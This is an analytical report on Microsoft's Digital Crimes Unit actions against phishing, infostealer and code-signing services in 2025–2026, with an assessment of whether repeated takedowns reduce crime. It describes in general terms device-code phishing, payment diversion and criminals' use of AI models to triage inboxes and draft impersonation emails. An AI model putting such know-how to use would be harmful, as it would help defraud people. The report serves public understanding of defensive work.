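After suing Storm-2139, the Digital Crimes Unit went back to pursuing businesses that supply other criminals, as it had with Fake ONNX. Between May 2025 and October 2026 it acted against malware sellers, phishing services, a business that rented out computers and another that made malware look legitimate. Some of them shared customers, and Masada argued that hitting one after another would make crime more expensive. The best test of his argument so far is Tycoon 2FA, a phishing service that seemed to recover within days of a seizure in March 2026 but had lost most of its volume by June.

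### Lumma Stealer and the call centres in India

Lumma Stealer is an infostealer, a program that copies passwords, card numbers and cryptocurrency wallets from an infected computer. Its main developer, who is based in Russia and calls himself "Shamel", sold it on Telegram and Russian-language forums. Ordinary packages cost $250 to $1,000, and the source code $20,000. In November 2023 he told a researcher that he had about 400 active clients. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* (2025), the malware infected more than 394,000 Windows computers between 16 March and 16 May 2025.

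Microsoft sued over the Lumma malware on 13 May in the federal court for the Northern District of Georgia. Under the court's order, the Digital Crimes Unit seized about 2,300 domains or had them suspended or blocked. Microsoft planned to redirect more than 1,300 of them to its sinkholes. The Justice Department seized Lumma's central control system and disrupted the marketplaces that sold the malware. Europol and the Japan Cybercrime Control Center, a nonprofit, had local infrastructure suspended. Masada spoke for the unit in Computer Weekly's *Microsoft raises posse to target dangerous Lumma malware*.

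Microsoft announced no arrests, and it cited Shamel's freedom to operate as a reason for governments to deal with safe havens. The seizure also could not take back any source code that Shamel had already sold.

Two weeks later, Masada announced a case involving police raids in India. On 28 May, the country's Central Bureau of Investigation searched 19 places, arrested six people and closed two call centres that had allegedly posed as Microsoft's technical support. Their targets were older people in Japan, who saw false security warnings on their screens with a number to call. The Japanese nonprofit passed details of these warnings to the DCU, which traced the network and alerted the police in both countries. About 90% of the 200 people affected were over 50, according to Microsoft's *Cross-border collaboration* (2025). Masada wrote that the unit had shifted its focus from individual call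 centres to the people at the top and their technical infrastructure.

### RaccoonO365

RaccoonO365 rented out phishing kits that imitated Microsoft's emails and sign-in pages. A subscriber could enter up to 9,000 target addresses a day and use the kit to get around two-step login. In his September 2025 post for Microsoft, Masada wrote that criminals had used the kits to steal at least 5,000 Microsoft passwords in 94 countries since July 2024. They had also attacked at least 20 American healthcare organisations, which is why Health-ISAC, a nonprofit through which the health sector shares information about cyberattacks, joined the lawsuit.

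The federal court for the Southern District of New York let Microsoft seize 338 websites. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company the group used, separately removed hundreds of the group's domains and accounts in early September.

Masada named Joshua Ogundipe, a Nigerian resident, as the group's leader and said he had probably written most of its code. The group had accidentally exposed a secret cryptocurrency wallet, which helped investigators identify him. It had taken in at least $100,000, which Microsoft thought came from 100 to 200 subscriptions. Masada warned that customers with that many subscriptions could send hundreds of millions of malicious emails a year. That figure assumes heavy daily use, and he did not say how many emails customers actually sent.

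The DCU made a criminal referral, and police in Nigeria arrested people linked to RaccoonO365 in December 2025. Microsoft's *Defending the gates*, published in March 2026, mentions the service's "now-arrested developer" but does not name the developer, so it does not establish that the police arrested Ogundipe.

### RedVDS

RedVDS rented out virtual computers, which run in a data centre and are controlled by the customer over the internet. They ran unlicensed copies of Windows and cost as little as $24 a month, and the business offered a loyalty programme. Criminals used them to send phishing emails and host scams, then discarded them. In one month, more than 2,600 of these machines sent Microsoft's customers an average of one million phishing messages a day, according to Microsoft (2026). Microsoft linked RedVDS to break-ins at more than 191,000 organisations since September 2025.

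Many of the financial losses came from payment diversion. A criminal gets into an email account, reads the messages until a large payment is due, then impersonates one of the parties and sends new bank details. H2-Pharma, a drug company in Alabama, lost more than $7.3 million this way, and a condominium association in Florida lost nearly $500,000. Both joined Microsoft as plaintiffs, whereas none of the women in the Storm-2139 images was a party to that lawsuit.

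Microsoft announced legal action against RedVDS in the United States and the United Kingdom on 14 January 2026. *Fraud as a service*, by Walsh, Mercer and Bugg, notes that the UK claim was the company's first civil cybercrime claim there. Microsoft seized the two domains that hosted the RedVDS marketplace and customer portal. Europol and German authorities, including Frankfurt prosecutors and the Brandenburg state police, also took part. By March, Microsoft said RedVDS had lost more than 95% of its infrastructure.

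In January Microsoft estimated reported US losses from RedVDS at about $40 million, and by July its list of cases put them at about $70 million. Both totals start in March 2025, and Microsoft gives no reason for the increase. Victims may have reported older frauds late, or investigators may have connected more of them to RedVDS. The higher total is therefore not evidence that the service kept causing losses after the seizure.

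### Tycoon 2FA

Tycoon 2FA sold phishing kits that bypassed two-step login using the same kind of relay as Fake ONNX. It had operated since 2023, and Microsoft linked it to about 96,000 victims, including more than 55,000 Microsoft customers. CyberScoop quotes Masada's estimate that in mid-2025 the service was behind about 62% of the phishing Microsoft stopped, including over 30 million emails in one month.

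That percentage is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's other figures. If 30 million emails were 62% of the total, Microsoft would have blocked about 50 million phishing emails that month. But Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports that the company detected 7.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about 2.5 billion a month. The 62% probably refers to a much narrower category of phishing.

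In early March 2026, with an order from the Southern District of New York, Microsoft seized 330 domains that hosted Tycoon 2FA's control panels and fake sign-in pages. Health-ISAC was again a co-plaintiff, and more than 100 of its members had fallen for the phishing. Police in Latvia, Lithuania, Portugal, Poland, Spain and the UK seized other parts of the infrastructure or took related measures. Europol coordinated the work through a programme that Microsoft had not used before. Microsoft named the main developer as Saad Fridi, whom it believes to be in Pakistan, but announced no arrest.

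### Fox Tempest and the Chinese-language services

Software companies sign their programs with a digital certificate, so that a computer can check who made a program and whether anyone has altered it. Fox Tempest charged criminals thousands of dollars to sign their malware. Its operators used false identities to open hundreds of Microsoft accounts and obtain real certificates.

Masada announced the case on 19 May 2026. According to his post, Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026), the unit seized the service's website and took hundreds of its virtual machines offline. It also named Vanilla Tempest, a ransomware group that had used the service, as a co-conspirator. Customers complained of trouble getting access, and Fox Tempest responded by trying to move them to another code-signing service.

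In October the unit acted against three connected Chinese-language services. Two, CoGUI and Iron Man, sold kits for imitating banks, postal companies and government offices. The third, YAM Store, sold stolen and fraudulent Microsoft and Google accounts that criminals could use to send their messages. According to Masada, the case began with a 2025 warning from Japanese police about messages aimed at people in Japan (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft takes down 3 major phishing platforms used by Chinese cybercriminals*).

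Microsoft worked with Japan's National Police Agency and Health-ISAC, obtained a US court order to take over domains, and disabled more than 20,000 accounts tied to YAM Store. Since January, criminals had used the three services to send Microsoft's customers more than 750 million messages. Microsoft's *The hidden network* (2026) uses separate names for the kit sellers and the marketplace but treats them as parts of one network.

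### How criminals and investigators used AI

In most of these cases, criminals used AI to improve existing frauds. The network behind the Indian call centres used it to find potential victims, produce pop-up warnings and translate them into Japanese. RaccoonO365 advertised an AI product called AI-MailCheck, though an advertisement is weak evidence that the product worked. RedVDS customers used AI tools to pick valuable targets and write realistic email threads. They also swapped faces in videos or cloned voices in hundreds of cases, but 191,000 organisations were compromised, so most of the harm did not depend on deepfakes.

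AI was much more central to EvilTokens, a phishing service that Masada announced action against in September 2026. Its customers got into email accounts by abusing a sign-in method meant for televisions, printers and other devices without a convenient keyboard. Such a device normally shows a short code, which its owner enters on a Microsoft page on a phone or computer. With EvilTokens, the criminal started the sign-in and sent the code to the victim. When the victim entered it on the genuine Microsoft page, the criminal gained access to the account, which could continue even after the victim changed their password.

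The AI then read the victim's inbox. It could summarise and translate emails, find discussions of bank transfers, work out who controlled payments and draft messages in the name of someone those people trusted. Microsoft said this work used to take criminals days or weeks and now took minutes. Masada said that AI "helped them decide who to target, who to impersonate" (Greig, *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*, 2026). He linked the service to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at over 10,000 organisations. OpenAI helped with the disruption, and Microsoft said the service had used several AI models.

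The two men arrested by London police were released on bail while the investigation continued. Greig gives the service's price as $1,500 to join and $500 a month, while Roberts (2026), in *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'*, gives $100 to $300 a month. Roberts also reports that the operators collected about $1.1 million starting in October 2025, four months before the date Masada gave for the service's launch.

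The DCU used AI to investigate Amadey, which criminals use to install other malware, and the infostealer StealC. Investigators analysed the code by asking questions in plain English, using tools including Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Different people had developed the two programs, but the unit says the analysis showed that both relied on the same infrastructure. It says finding this connection took minutes and would have taken hours or days by hand.

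Microsoft's lawyers then used RICO, the racketeering law they had used in the Storm-2139 case, to treat StealC and Amadey as part of one conspiracy. They sued five John Does in the Southern District of Florida on 10 June 2026. The court granted a temporary restraining order the next day and a preliminary injunction on 7 July, according to the filings on Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026). Microsoft's *StealC and Amadey* (2026) describes how the unit identified more than 200 domains and internet addresses that controlled the malware and moved to shut them down. The unit also found more than 18,000 victims' computers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol-Led Operation Endgame Takes Down StealC and Amadey Infostealers*.

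The time saved is plausible, but Microsoft sells Copilot and has an interest in praising it. Sharing servers also does not prove a conspiracy, since two criminals can use the same servers without working together, as two RedVDS customers could. A preliminary injunction does not settle whether these defendants worked together.

### Does sustained pressure work?

Masada argues that seizing a service imposes rebuilding costs on it and also damages other services that depend on it, though he does not claim that a seizure shuts the service down for good. Its customers move to another supplier, which the unit then goes after. He thinks this stops any one service from staying dominant and gradually makes the business riskier and more expensive.

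Some operators have become more careful. Tycoon 2FA's operator, who had been in touch with the developer of RaccoonO365, refused to sell to Microsoft's investigators and required a trusted intermediary. Such checks probably drive away some real customers, but they make the service harder to investigate.

Microsoft treats the movement of customers between services as a sign that pressure works, but it fits Masada's argument less well because it also helped Tycoon 2FA grow after the action against Fake ONNX. If crime were becoming more expensive, criminals should be paying more for comparable tools. Microsoft has not published prices over time that would show this, and the reported prices for EvilTokens conflict.

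Reports that Tycoon 2FA came back are based on *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown*, by the security company CrowdStrike. Its findings suggest that the operation against the service had almost no lasting effect. CrowdStrike saw the service's daily activity fall to 25% of its earlier level on 4 and 5 March, then return to normal. The number of compromised cloud accounts that its staff had to deal with each day also returned to normal. The attackers had not changed their methods.

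Microsoft's figures for the first two months also show a limited effect. Emails linked to Tycoon 2FA fell by 15% in March and another 22% in April. They then fell by 74% in May and 20% in June, to 1.2 million. Both companies' figures can be right, because CrowdStrike was tracking attacks on its own customers while Microsoft was counting emails, and CrowdStrike described the service before its steepest decline.

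Microsoft reports a total decline of 92%, which somewhat overstates the fall after the seizure. The figure compares June with the average for the second half of 2025, 15.1 million emails a month. Volumes were already well below that average before the seizure, having dropped by 54% in January and recovered only partly in February. Based on Microsoft's monthly percentages, they fell by about 86% between February, the last full month before the seizure, and June.

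Even 86% is a large fall, but its cause is less certain. Microsoft credits the disruption but has not explained why the biggest drop came two months later. Tycoon 2FA had lost the Cloudflare protection that made its pages harder to detect and remove, and from late March it moved many of its sites to Russian .ru addresses. These problems may have driven customers away slowly.

The January drop might be an example of damage to one service spreading to another. Many Tycoon 2FA customers sent their emails from RedVDS machines, and Microsoft thinks the action against RedVDS and the end of the holiday season may each have contributed. Volumes rose by 44% in February, so any effect of the RedVDS seizure was at least partly temporary.

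It is harder to tell whether crime fell overall. Microsoft found that no single service had replaced Tycoon 2FA at a similar scale by June, and the number of phishing emails it detected fell from 2.7 billion in April to 2.4 billion in June. Over the same period, scam calls through its Teams chat software rose to nearly ten times their mid-2025 level, though there is no evidence that Tycoon 2FA's customers were making them. The Chinese-language services also remained active throughout. Their 750 million messages average about 80 million a month, several times Tycoon 2FA's average in late 2025, if Microsoft counted both the same way.

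There is less evidence about Lumma, but it suggests that criminals continued to use the malware. Fox Tempest began operating in May 2025, the month of the Lumma seizure, and Masada's post about Fox Tempest lists Lumma among the malware that Vanilla Tempest had deployed through the service in recent attacks. Microsoft's case list describes the disruption of Lumma as "ongoing". The unit has added Lumma to its automated programme of copyright removal notices, but the list gives no infection count later than the 394,000 infected computers of spring 2025.

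Masada replies that he expects criminals to rebuild. In the RaccoonO365 post he wrote that "filing a lawsuit is just the start" and promised further legal steps against any new infrastructure. In the Fox Tempest post he wrote that disruptions are "never one-and-done". The Tycoon 2FA case partly supports this reply, since anyone who judged the action in March would have missed the collapse in May. But if a service's decline counts as success and its return only as a reason to continue, no result can count against the strategy. Microsoft could make the strategy testable by saying in advance how far a service's activity should fall, and for how long.
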